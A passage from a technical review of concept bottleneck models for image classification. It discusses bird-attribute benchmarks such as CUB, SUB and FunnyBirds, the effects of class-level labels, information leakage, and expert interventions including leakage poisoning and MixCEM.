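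Concept labels can also reduce the number of images that a developer needs. Koh and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, using ten findings that radiologists had recorded for each image. With about a quarter of the data, a sequential bottleneck did as well as a standard network did with all of it. They also analysed a simple linear case with $d$ input numbers and $k$ concepts. With a large training set, the bottleneck's excess error, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

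$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\frac{v_{\text{label}}}{v_{\text{label}} + v_{\text{concept}}}$$

where $v_{\text{label}}$ is the variance of the noise in the labels and $v_{\text{concept}}$ that of the noise in the concepts. With ten concepts, 1,000 input numbers and labels ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is 0.1. Concepts save the most data when there are few of them and people can judge them more reliably than the final label. The formula applies only to new images from the same source, and the knee experiment did not test a new hospital either.

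Ahammed and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds comes closer to giving different methods the same labels, but it does not test bird concepts. It counts two concepts and treats the four groups of bird and background as combinations of class and concept, so the "concepts" were apparently the land and water backgrounds. One network learned to predict these as well as the type of bird, using the same information as group DRO.

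| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network that also learns to report the concepts | 92.0% | 81.6% |
| IVQ-CBM, a 2026 concept bottleneck | 91.0% | 77.6% |
| SemCovNet, the paper's own concept method | 92.6% | 83.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.9% | 88.2% |

Group DRO makes better use of background labels than training the network to predict them as concepts. This is unsurprising because a network that predicts the background accurately may still use it to identify the bird. Unlike labels for the wing or bill, background labels do not direct the network towards the bird's own features.

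The same paper also compared methods that all used CUB's labels for bird properties, or concepts. The researchers chose 24 pairs of a species and a concept and removed varying amounts of the training evidence for each pair, up to all of it, while keeping the species and the concept in other combinations. They tested how well a linear classifier could read the concept from each network's internal representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. With all the evidence removed, a network with ordinary concept training scored 0.665 and a version of group DRO that grouped examples by concept scored 0.660, a difference far smaller than the margins of error. Unlike on Waterbirds, neither way of using the labels had a clear advantage, but this experiment tested missing combinations of species and concept, not a change of background.

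## Tests of attribute predictors on unseen classes and edited birds

TravelingBirds put familiar species in new places. Researchers first used attribute predictors for the harder task of recognising kinds of animal absent from the training pictures. Later tests change a single attribute of a familiar bird. Both kinds of test check whether a network recognises a known attribute in a new combination, which is the first of the three meanings of "unseen attribute".

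### Recognising an animal from its description

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, proposed to recognise animals without any training pictures of them. People supply a table of the attributes that each animal has. The system learns to predict these attributes from pictures of other animals, then looks up which row of the table fits a new picture best. In its simplest form, the score of class $y$ for picture $x$ is

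$$\text{score}(y) = \prod_k P(a_k = a_k^{(y)} \mid x)$$

where $a_k^{(y)}$ is the value that the table gives for attribute $k$ of class $y$. Suppose the training pictures include tigers and horses but no zebras, and the system gives a new picture a probability of 0.9 for stripes and 0.8 for hooves. The zebra then scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the tiger (stripes, no hooves) 0.18 and the horse (hooves, no stripes) 0.08.

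This is a concept bottleneck in which a handwritten table replaces the trained label predictor. If the table is correct, errors come from the concept encoder, which has to recognise stripes on an animal that otherwise looks nothing like a tiger.

Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, tested attribute predictors on the bird photographs in CUB, withholding 50 of the 200 species from training. A single network that predicted all the attributes from the whole bird identified 47.9% of the unseen birds when choosing among those 50 species, where guessing would give 2%. Five region networks, each given only a crop of the head, wing, body, tail or legs, reached 63.1%.

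A birdwatcher rarely knows in advance whether a bird's species was in the training set. When all 200 species were possible answers, the region networks identified 73.7% of the familiar birds but only 25.1% of the unseen ones. Subtracting a constant from the score of every familiar species lowered the first figure to 59.3% and raised the second to 54.7%. This suggests that the networks had useful information about the unseen birds but were biased towards familiar species. However, the researchers chose the constant using the test pictures, which inflates the result.

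### Attributes that occur together

One reason for such a bias is that certain attributes tend to occur together. If most of the yellow-winged birds in the training set also have short bills, a network can use the bill to predict the wing colour, but this fails on a yellow-winged bird with a long bill. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, tried to prevent this by grouping attributes by meaning and reducing the features that different attributes share. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, found that concept bottleneck models had trouble identifying attributes when the concepts were highly correlated.

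Ngo and colleagues tested attribute prediction on unseen classes using FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds in 50 classes, each with its own combination of beak, eye, foot, tail and wing. They withheld ten classes from training, but every variant of every part still appeared in the other 40. A joint concept bottleneck model (CBM), whose concept encoder and label predictor are trained together, identified each part correctly in 94% to 99% of pictures of the training classes. On the unseen classes, its accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails.

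The usual scoring method largely hid this failure because it allowed only the ten unseen classes as answers. Scored this way, the joint model was right 68% of the time, compared with 81% for networks that each received a crop of one part. With all 50 classes allowed, the joint model was right 9% of the time and the cropped networks 68%. When the joint model predicted the wrong tail for an unseen bird, the predicted attributes usually matched a familiar class, which does not cause a wrong answer if that class is excluded.

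To check whether one part influences the answer about another, the researchers covered parts of the picture. Suppose that wing 2 mostly occurs with tail 7 in training, and a new bird has wing 2 and tail 4. If the network answers "tail 7", and does so less often once the wing is covered, then the wing was affecting its answer about the tail. The measure is

$$\lambda = P(\text{usual partner} \mid \text{other part visible}) - P(\text{usual partner} \mid \text{other part covered})$$

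averaged over all pairs of parts. With the other part visible, the joint model wrongly reported its usual partner in 12% to 16% of cases, and covering that part removed about two fifths of these errors. The cropped networks made the error in at most 0.3% of cases. So some of the joint model's mistakes do come from reading one part off another, but this leaves many unexplained.

Ngo and colleagues also varied the training labels, because 41% of FunnyBirds training pictures lack at least one part. With class-level labels, every picture of a class has the same concept values, so a bird without a tail is still labelled with the tail of its class. The table shows how often models were wrong on unseen classes when exactly one class in the description table matched the parts they predicted.

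| Model | Labels for every part of the class | Labels for visible parts only |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all parts, whole picture | 93.3% | 60.1% |
| One network per part, whole picture | 33.0% | 5.6% |
| One network per part, cropped to that part | – | 0.5% |

In the right-hand column, the models also treated a part as missing if a separate network could not find it. More accurate labels, separate networks and cropping were each associated with fewer errors. Madan and colleagues also found that separate networks helped, in their case with cars and viewpoints. More training did not help the joint model, which was still wrong in over 90% of these cases after six times as many passes through the data. Pasting in parts from other classes during training helped, but the error rate was still 71%.

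Cropping requires training pictures with the parts marked, and the cropped version was about nine percentage points less accurate than the joint model on familiar classes. It also worked much less well on photographs of real traffic signs, where 67% of its answers about unseen signs were wrong by the same measure, compared with 99.8% for the joint model. Most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms, especially rare ones, so correlated attributes were not the only difficulty.

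### Changing one attribute of a bird

An unseen species may differ from every familiar one in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a network got it wrong. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tried to change just one attribute of each bird in *SUB*, a benchmark of 38,400 generated pictures of 33 CUB species. It has 50 pictures for each of 768 pairs of a species and a new attribute, such as a cardinal with a spotted breast. The 32 new attributes are colours, patterns and one bill shape, all found on other birds in CUB.

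The pictures come from FLUX, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Asking FLUX for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures at once from the same noise, one from the request "a blue jay with a yellow crown" and the other from "a bird with a yellow crown", which is easier. At each step, FLUX predicts the noise to remove from each picture. Where the two predictions were similar, the researchers replaced both with their average, and elsewhere they left them alone. The share of values they averaged depended on the remaining time $t$, which runs from 1 down to 0:

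$$\eta(t) = \left(\frac{t - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2}\right)^{10}$$

These settings are for colours and shapes. The share is 100% until $t = 0.9$, about 21% at $t = 0.8$ and 0.1% at $t = 0.55$, so the two pictures develop together at first and then almost independently. The yellow crown can form early, and the rest of the bird can still become a blue jay. The researchers then discarded the second picture.

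They selected the species, attributes and pictures in several steps:

1. They generated 20 ordinary pictures of each CUB species and kept the 33 species for which an existing bird classifier got all 20 right.
2. They used InternVL, a model that answers questions about images, to label attributes in real CUB photographs. They kept the 45 attributes on which it was at least 90% accurate.
3. For each of the 1,485 pairs of species and attribute, they generated 500 pictures. They discarded those in which InternVL did not find the new attribute and kept the 50 about which it was most confident. Pairs with fewer than 50 acceptable pictures dropped out, which left 831.
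4. Volunteers checked 40 pictures per attribute. The researchers removed attributes and pairs that often looked wrong, pairs in which too much else had changed, and birds that already had the "new" attribute.

Volunteers judged 98.9% of the new attributes in the finished set to be correct, but for six of the 33 species, at most half of the pictures they checked were recognisable as that species. Bader and colleagues accept this because the bird only has to show the attribute in an unfamiliar combination. For those six species, however, it is only approximately true that one attribute changed.

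### Detecting the new attribute and dropping the old one

A network should predict the new attribute and stop predicting the one it replaced. The table gives both scores for some of the models that Bader and colleagues tested, along with accuracy on the same attributes in real CUB photographs. The "Average" column gives the mean of the two scores. The detection scores cover only the 17 SUB attributes that are among the 112 that CBMs usually learn.

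| Model | Labels in training | New attribute detected | Old attribute dropped | Average | Real CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | Class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 95.9% |
| Joint CBM | Class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% | 96.1% |
| One network per concept | Class-level | 0.4% | 100% | 50.2% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | Class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% | 77.9% |
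| Independent CBM | Per image | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53.2% | 81.6% |
| Joint CBM | Per image | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% | 83.4% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 79.4% |

The two scores need to be considered together. The design with a separate network for each concept, which Heidemann and colleagues had recommended, marked the old attribute absent every time, but only because it hardly ever predicted that any attribute was present. A model that always predicts "absent" would score 0% on the new attribute and 100% on the old one, while random guessing would score 50% on each, so both would average 50%. The independent and joint CBMs with class-level labels averaged slightly less than that. The concept embedding model, a variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, did clearly better but was still far behind people.

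The fall from 95.9% on real birds to 40.8% on edited ones exaggerates the damage, because the 40.8% counts only attributes that are present, whereas the 95.9% apparently also counts attributes the model correctly called absent. The network per concept scored 78.3% on real birds while presumably answering "absent" nearly every time, so only about 22% of the labels in that test can be "present". The independent CBM got 4.1% of all labels wrong. Even if every error was a missed attribute, it still detected roughly 81% of the attributes present in real birds. The like-for-like drop is therefore probably from above 80% to 40.8%, which is still large.

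Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the predicted species instead of from the picture. They show an edited blue jay for which a CBM predicted exactly the same concepts as for an ordinary one. However, this cannot fully explain the results, because a model that always copied the concepts of the original species would score 0% on both tests. The independent CBM detected the new attribute in two fifths of the pictures and stopped predicting the old one in half, so the edits did affect its predictions.

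### Why "blue crown" can come to mean "blue jay"

The independent and joint CBMs in the first rows learned from Koh and colleagues' class-level labels, so every photograph of a blue jay had the label "blue crown", even if the head was hidden. The table shows two rules that an encoder could learn for this concept:

| Photograph | Label for "blue crown" | Rule 1: the crown looks blue | Rule 2: the bird is a blue jay or another blue-crowned species |
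|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay, head visible | present | present | present |
| Blue jay, head hidden | present | absent | present |
| Cardinal | absent | absent | absent |
| Blue jay with a yellow crown (edited) | not in training | **absent** | **present** |

Both rules fit the labels of the clear photographs equally well, but only the species rule fits the label of the photograph with the hidden head. The labels therefore slightly favour the wrong rule, as the smudged circles favoured colour in the earlier example.

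Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how far the two kinds of label differ. The class-level labels match the original annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, or 84% counting only annotations the annotator was certain about. A network that identified the species and looked up its attributes would score 100% on the class-level labels without examining any of the parts. Saralajew and colleagues therefore regard an accuracy well above 82% as a sign that a model is predicting what is typical of the species. This goes a little too far, because some of the mismatches are annotators' mistakes, which a network that read every visible part correctly would not repeat. But predicting what is typical of the species explains why, in the SUB results, models are much more accurate than people on real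 birds (95.9% against 79.4%) yet less accurate than people, by a wider margin, on edited birds. The 79.4% is how often the annotators of individual photographs agreed with the majority for the species.

Saralajew and colleagues trained a network whose features each cover only a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so that they could trace each concept score to the part of the bird that produced it. The patch was close to the head in 80% of cases for head concepts, but close to the body in only 18% of cases for body concepts, for which the network often used the head instead. A bird's head is very distinctive, so it is a good way to identify the species and hence all the attributes in the species' list. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.14.

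This network could use only part of the bird for each score, and it still learned to use the wrong part. Restricting a network to small patches therefore doesn't guarantee that it uses the right one. Ngo and colleagues' region networks avoid this shortcut because someone specified which part of the bird each one uses.

### Why labelling each photograph was not enough

In Bader and colleagues' tests, the independent CBM detected fewer new attributes when trained on the original annotations of each photograph than when trained on class-level labels (32.8% against 40.8%). This suggests that class-level labels are not the only reason it misses new attributes.

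This is partly because the model answers "present" less readily with per-image labels. It also dropped the old attribute more often, and the average of the two scores rose from 46.2% to 53.2%. The model was even more cautious when the labels recorded how confident the annotator was instead of a plain yes or no. With per-image labels of this kind, the independent CBM detected 11.2% of the new attributes and dropped 91.6% of the old ones. So per-image labels seem to have helped a little, although the detection score alone doesn't show it.

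Ngo and colleagues also used a measure that depends less on how readily a model predicts that an attribute is present. They counted how often the new value, such as "black crown", scored higher than the species' usual value for the same attribute, such as "blue crown". With per-image labels, this share rose from 44.4% to 52.3% for the network that received the whole bird, and from 55.9% to 62.8% for the region networks.

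These gains are modest, probably for several reasons. One is noise in the crowdworkers' original labels. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of a bird's head for which the annotator had also filled in attributes of the body and tail. Better labelling also can't add combinations that don't occur in nature. Real blue jays have blue crowns, so the two remain linked in the photographs however carefully people label them. Other blue-crowned species weaken the link, but nothing in the data penalises a network for predicting "blue crown" whenever it detects a blue jay. A yellow-crowned blue jay would be the counterexample that the theory section calls for, and only an edited picture can show one.

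Per-image labels reduced the patch-based network's reliance on the head but did not remove it. The patch was close to the body for 46% of body concepts, up from 18%, but close to the tail for only 8% of tail concepts and to the legs for only 4% of leg concepts. Small parts are often hidden or blurred in photographs, so their labels are probably among the least reliable.

The design of the network also matters. In the FunnyBirds experiment, the labels for visible parts were exact, but a single network for all parts was still wrong in 60% of the cases where its reported parts fitted just one class. Label noise is therefore almost certainly not the only cause.

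### The edit or the generated picture?

Unlike CUB's photographs, SUB's pictures are computer-generated and show birds with a changed attribute. A network may make errors on a picture because it is generated, even if nothing about the bird is unusual. People had no trouble with the pictures, but this is weak evidence about networks, which can detect traces that people barely notice, as the experiments with JPEG settings showed.

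The obvious control is to test the CBM on unedited birds from the same generator. If it predicts "blue crown" as often for unedited generated blue jays as for photographs of blue jays, the generator is not the cause of its errors on edited birds. Bader and colleagues do not report such a test for their concept models. The closest test they report is the first selection step, in which a bird classifier recognised all 20 ordinary generated pictures of each chosen species. This suggests that the generated birds look broadly right, but the step used a different network and a different task, and the researchers made those pictures by ordinary prompting, without linking one picture to another.

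The missing control affects both scores. A CBM might fail to detect a new attribute because the generated feathers have an unusual texture. The texture might also make it stop predicting the old attribute, which would be scored as correct even though the model did not respond to the change in attribute.

Ngo and colleagues compared the edited birds with real photographs of the same species. The table shows how often three kinds of model scored the new value higher than the usual one. The third is a simplified attribute prototype network, which finds the part of the picture that best matches each attribute.

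| Model | Edited birds | Real photographs | Edited birds, head attributes | Edited birds, other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, whole bird | 44.4% | 15.8% | 32.9% | 52.5% |
| Region networks | 55.9% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 71.9% |
| Attribute prototype network | 60.1% | 31.6% | 57.3% | 62.0% |

All three models preferred the new value much more often for the edited birds than for real ones, so the claim that concept predictions do not depend on the picture is too strong. The prototype network has the highest score on edited birds, but it often prefers the "new" value for ordinary birds too. The region networks show the largest increase over real photographs, at 42 percentage points against about 29 for each of the other two models. However, the edited birds differ from the real photographs in being both edited and generated, so this comparison still cannot separate the effect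 of the edit from that of the generator. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing other results, so it is more exploratory than a planned test.

The region networks did well on the wing, breast and tail but badly on the head, where a single network had to predict 112 attributes. If the generated pictures had simply confused the models, all kinds of attribute would probably have suffered. Splitting the head network into five, for the bill, crown and forehead, eye, throat and nape, raised the share for head attributes from 33% to 42%, with no increase on real photographs. For the crown and forehead, the share rose from 43% to 54%. This is consistent with interference between attributes read from the same crop, although the five networks together also had more capacity.

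Results for eye colour hardly improved, from 0.3% to 1.7%. The prototype network gave the new eye colour the higher score in 77.5% of edited pictures, but also in 65.8% of real photographs, so much of its apparent success came from a bias towards unusual eye colours. Eyes take up very few pixels, and a model may be unable to detect their colour in a picture of this size.

Another result from Ngo and colleagues seems to conflict with the simplest form of Bader and colleagues' explanation. If a network fails on an edited blue jay because it has memorised that species' concepts, it should do better on edited birds of species it was not trained on. The whole-bird network preferred the new value in 45.7% of such pictures, barely more than the 44.4% for species it was trained on. It may have treated each new species as the most similar one in its training set, or inferred the crown from the wings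 and breast, as the joint model inferred tails in FunnyBirds. In either case, the failure does not seem to require memorising individual species.

### Vision-language models as attribute detectors

CLIP and similar models learn from captions and have no list of 200 species with fixed attributes to memorise. Bader and colleagues tested six of these models on SUB with a different task. For each attribute, the model had to choose either "none" or one value from the full set, such as all the crown colours.

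The best vision-language model, EVA-CLIP, chose the new value in 46.8% of the pictures. Guessing would give 9.3%, and people reached 92.4%. The 46.8% is not comparable with the concept embedding model's 45.7%, because guessing would give 50% in that model's task.

When the models were wrong, they tended somewhat to choose the attribute the bird would normally have. They chose it in 18% to 27% of the pictures, two to three times as often as guessing would. Bader and colleagues describe this as a form of hallucination. A likely reason is that captions and photographs on the web link the general look of a blue jay with blue, though the test cannot rule out that the models were responding to blue feathers elsewhere on the bird.

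These models seem to be poor at naming bird attributes in general, so unfamiliar combinations may not be their main problem. On real CUB photographs, they scored between 77.6% and 78.6% in the same kind of task, where guessing gives 73.3%. The class-level labels are also a poor standard, since the original annotators scored only 69.3%, below chance, when Bader and colleagues compared their answers with those labels.

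InternVL, which answers questions instead of matching pictures to texts, was accurate enough on 45 attributes in real photographs to serve as the filter. This suggests that newer kinds of model can name at least some bird attributes much more reliably. SUB can't be used to score InternVL fairly, because it contains only pictures that InternVL had already got right.

### Benchmarks since SUB

Newer benchmarks include the unedited picture. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built synCUB from pairs of synthetic birds that differ in one attribute, such as a solid belly in one picture and a striped belly in the other. They use it to test sparse autoencoders, the small networks that Rao and colleagues used to extract concepts from CLIP. Let $z$ be 1 if any of the units matched to "striped belly" is active and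 0 otherwise. The response to adding stripes is

$$\delta_{\text{add}} = z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}$$

If a unit is active for both birds, the response is 0, even when the generated style alone activates it, because both pictures have that style. SUB lacks this control. Klotz and colleagues found that autoencoders with more units matched the human annotations better but tended to respond less appropriately to the edits. As with the concept models, a good match with labels did not guarantee a good response to an edit. Klotz and colleagues designed the test for autoencoders, but the same before-and-after comparison would work for a CBM.

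*ReactBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about pictures. It starts from an object's common attributes, meaning those recorded for at least a fifth of the object's labelled examples. An editing program replaces one of them with a plausible but rare alternative, and the models answer questions about both the original and the edited picture.

Other researchers have moved away from birds altogether. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, examined 123 papers on concept models published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB. They list noisy or missing labels and subjective concepts among CUB's faults. They also question its purpose, since correcting a bird's attributes has no clear practical benefit.

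Their alternative includes a program that draws robots whose nine body features each have two options, such as a square or round head. A researcher can set how often each combination occurs and how many labels are wrong, and so can vary correlated concepts and noisy labels separately, whereas CUB has both at once. The robots' feet also come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat, and a researcher can leave one shape out of the training set. Asking a network whether that unfamiliar foot is pointed tests it on a new value of an attribute. SUB does not test this because all its colours and patterns occur on other birds in CUB.

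## Experiments on leaked information and expert correction

Developers intend a concept bottleneck to pass only named concepts to the label predictor, but it passes them as numerical scores, which can leak other information. For example, suppose the encoder's score for "yellow wing" is about 0.9 for goldfinches and 0.7 for yellow warblers. Both scores mean "yellow", but the label predictor could learn that a score above 0.8 indicates a goldfinch.

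Leakage matters for generalisation because the difference between concept scores of 0.7 and 0.9 may come from the background, or from something else that changes in a new place. It also complicates interventions, in which an expert replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one. Setting either score to 1 removes any information the label predictor had learned to use from the difference between them.

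### Odd or even, from "is it a 4?"

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when the concepts have no bearing on the label. They took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a CBM to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining digit, so a label predictor given their true values could only guess and would be right 50% of the time. The researchers trained the encoder first, without the odd and even labels, so its training did not reward representing them. The finished model was still right 69% of the time.

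Information leaks because a concept score depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "yes" and "no". For example, a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its "is a 4" score can be slightly higher even though neither digit is a 4. The "is a 4" scores were strongly correlated (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone could distinguish odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. Even meaningless concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, leaked information this way, and using more of them leaked more information.

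Leaving a necessary concept off the list made the leakage worse. In one experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only the first two. If those two have the same sign, they determine the label; otherwise, the third number does. The best possible AUC from the two true concepts is therefore 0.875. A jointly trained CBM reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third number. Adding an unlabelled output did not stop information from leaking into the named ones, and the added output did not reliably learn the missing concept.

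Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor reduces how much each concept can leak, but a long enough list of concepts may still carry unintended information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with fractional scores and dropped to about 0.5 with rounded ones, as it should when concepts are uninformative. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about simple images.

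### One medical finding that does the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in Koh and colleagues' task of grading arthritis from ten findings on knee X-rays. They trained models with only one finding in the bottleneck and compared each with a label predictor given that finding's true value. The table gives the root mean square error of the grade for two of the findings and for all ten together.

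| Concepts in the bottleneck | Joint CBM | Sequential CBM | Independent CBM | True concept values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First finding only | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Eighth finding only | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| All ten findings | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

With only the eighth finding, the joint model did almost as well as with all ten, and far better than the finding's true value allows. Its score for that finding must have carried other information about the grade. The sequential and independent models performed much closer to what the true values allow. Sequential training still leaked information in the digit experiment, so it reduces leakage but doesn't always prevent it.

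The bottom row also suggests how much an expert could help. The independent model uses the same label predictor as the last column, so correcting all ten findings would cut its error from 0.44 to 0.16. Most of the model's error therefore came from its concept encoder, at least on X-rays from the same source as the training images.

Margeloiu and colleagues also computed saliency maps for bird concepts. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the one for leg colour missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) similarly found that a model could predict the length of a bird's bill without seeing the bill. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps are imperfect evidence, but these maps are consistent with the later finding that networks often predict concepts about a bird's body from its head.

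### Nothing in the loss keeps other information out

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage results from how CBMs are trained. The loss rewards each score for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, one component of the concept layer could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective.

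Their remedy is a further penalty. Let $z_j$ be the model's raw score for concept $j$, before any conversion to a probability. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2, \qquad t_j = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if the concept is present} \\ -3 & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

This pulls the scores of all yellow-winged birds towards the same value, which reduces any difference between the scores of goldfinches and warblers. Training also adds random noise to the scores, so small differences become harder to exploit. But the penalty applies only to training images, so the score may not be near 3 or −3 on an unfamiliar image.

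Removing leakage can also reduce accuracy if the named concepts do not determine the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a position paper, argues that some leakage is necessary when the concept list is incomplete. But the amount of leakage seems to matter for interventions. Parisini, Banerji and colleagues (2025) developed two measures, one for leakage between the concepts and the label and one for leakage between concepts, and found that both strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects it.

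### Right labels from wrong concepts

A model can also misuse its concepts without hiding extra information in their decimal values. Marconato and colleagues (2023) analysed reasoning shortcuts, in which a model predicts the right label using concepts that do not mean what their names suggest.

Suppose a driving system has two concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian", and a fixed rule to stop if either is present. During training, it receives feedback only on whether it should have stopped.

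| Scene | Correct concept | Concept the model reports | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, empty crossing | Red light | Red light | Stop (correct) |
| Green light, person crossing | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop (correct) |
| Green light, empty crossing | Neither | Neither | Go (correct) |

The model classifies pedestrians as red lights, but every decision it makes is right, so more training of the same kind would not correct the misclassification. If the developers then install the same concept encoder in an ambulance, which may pass red lights but has to stop for people, the ambulance will drive on when someone is crossing. Testing on the original task would not reveal this problem.

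Concept labels prevent this error if they include pedestrians at green lights, but not if the labels fit two meanings, as when "blue crown" could also mean "blue jay". Intervening to correct "red light" to "pedestrian" works in the example because the rule is fixed and uses the intended meanings. But a label predictor that learned from the encoder's misnamed outputs may respond wrongly to a correct value.

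### Correcting a plain bottleneck on noisy photographs

Expert help might be most useful on unfamiliar images. A doctor can often read a grainy X-ray that a network gets wrong, and could correct the predicted concepts by hand. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested whether such corrections make the final label correct. They trained concept models on clean images, then corrupted the test images with "salt and pepper" noise, which sets up to 10% of the colour values to their minimum or maximum. They corrected randomly chosen groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours, using the labels in the dataset.

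A plain CBM trained jointly on the bird photographs in CUB had these accuracies:

| Share of concept groups corrected | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 71.0% | 80.4% | 90.4% | 95.4% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Noisy photographs | 14.4% | 38.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% | 96.6% | 98.0% |

Without help, the model was nearly useless on noisy photographs. With every concept corrected, the noise made no difference at all.

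The two rows have to meet at 100%, because the expert has replaced everything the label predictor receives and nothing from the photograph remains. The match is therefore little evidence that the model is robust. This is also an easy case, since the complete list of class-level labels almost always identifies the species. The middle columns are more informative. With 40% of the groups corrected, noise still made the result about 13 percentage points worse.

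### Incomplete concept lists

Few real datasets have 112 labelled concepts that together determine the label. To imitate a shorter list, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly kept 22 of the concepts in CUB. They also used AwA2, a set of animal photographs with 50 classes and 85 concepts, and kept nine of the concepts, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". The table gives accuracy on clean images without corrections.

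| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The plain CBM lost between 11 and 15 percentage points with the shorter lists, while the concept embedding model (CEM) lost very little. For each concept, a CEM computes two lists of 16 or 32 numbers from the image. One list, $c^{+}$, represents the concept as present and the other, $c^{-}$, represents it as absent. The model mixes them according to the predicted probability $p$ that the concept is present:

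$$\hat{c} = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}$$

A plain CBM would pass on only $p$. The CEM's lists depend on the image, so they can also carry information that no named concept covers, such as the bird's size. This leakage is deliberate, and it explains why a CEM can work with nine concepts.

Correcting concepts can make a model less accurate if it erases leaked information that the model relies on. One version of the plain CBM passes on unbounded scores, which can carry more information than probabilities. With the shorter lists, this version became less accurate as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected more of its concepts.

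### Leakage poisoning

A correction to a CEM sets $p$ to 1 or 0, which selects the right list but does not change the numbers in it. If noise in the image has corrupted those numbers, they remain corrupted even after every concept has been set correctly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

The effect is clear on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object. CLIP automatically labelled these images for 143 concepts.

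| Share of concepts corrected | Plain CBM, clean | Plain CBM, noisy | CEM, clean | CEM, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81.6% | 51.3% | 83.4% | 42.2% |
| 60% | 88.9% | 81.6% | 88.2% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 75.3% |

With every concept corrected, the CEM was slightly better than the plain CBM on clean pictures and 14 percentage points worse on noisy ones. The concept values were the same for clean and noisy pictures, so the CEM's worse result on noisy ones must come from the rest of its representation.

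For example, suppose a label predictor receives a wing value $w$, which is 1 for yellow and −1 for black, and a side value $r$ that helps it identify other species. It predicts "goldfinch" if $2w + r$ is positive. On ordinary photographs, $r$ stays between −1 and 1, so the wing colour always determines the prediction. On a noisy photograph of a goldfinch, the model predicts a black wing and $r$ is −5. An expert corrects the wing to yellow, but the score is still negative ($2 - 5 = -3$), so the prediction is still wrong. A plain CBM has no $r$, so the same correction would work.

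CEMs had the best average score of the concept models on the edited birds in SUB, which tested a different kind of change. Extra information in the code may help a model respond to an unfamiliar crown colour in a clear picture but hurt its performance when the picture is degraded.

### A gate that depends on confidence

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed MixCEM to use the side information on familiar images and discard it on unfamiliar ones. It divides each list into a global part $\bar{c}$, which is the same for every image, and a residual $r(x)$ computed from the image $x$:

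$$c^{\pm} = \bar{c}^{\,\pm} + \big(1 - H(p)\big)\, r^{\pm}(x)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the concept prediction, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

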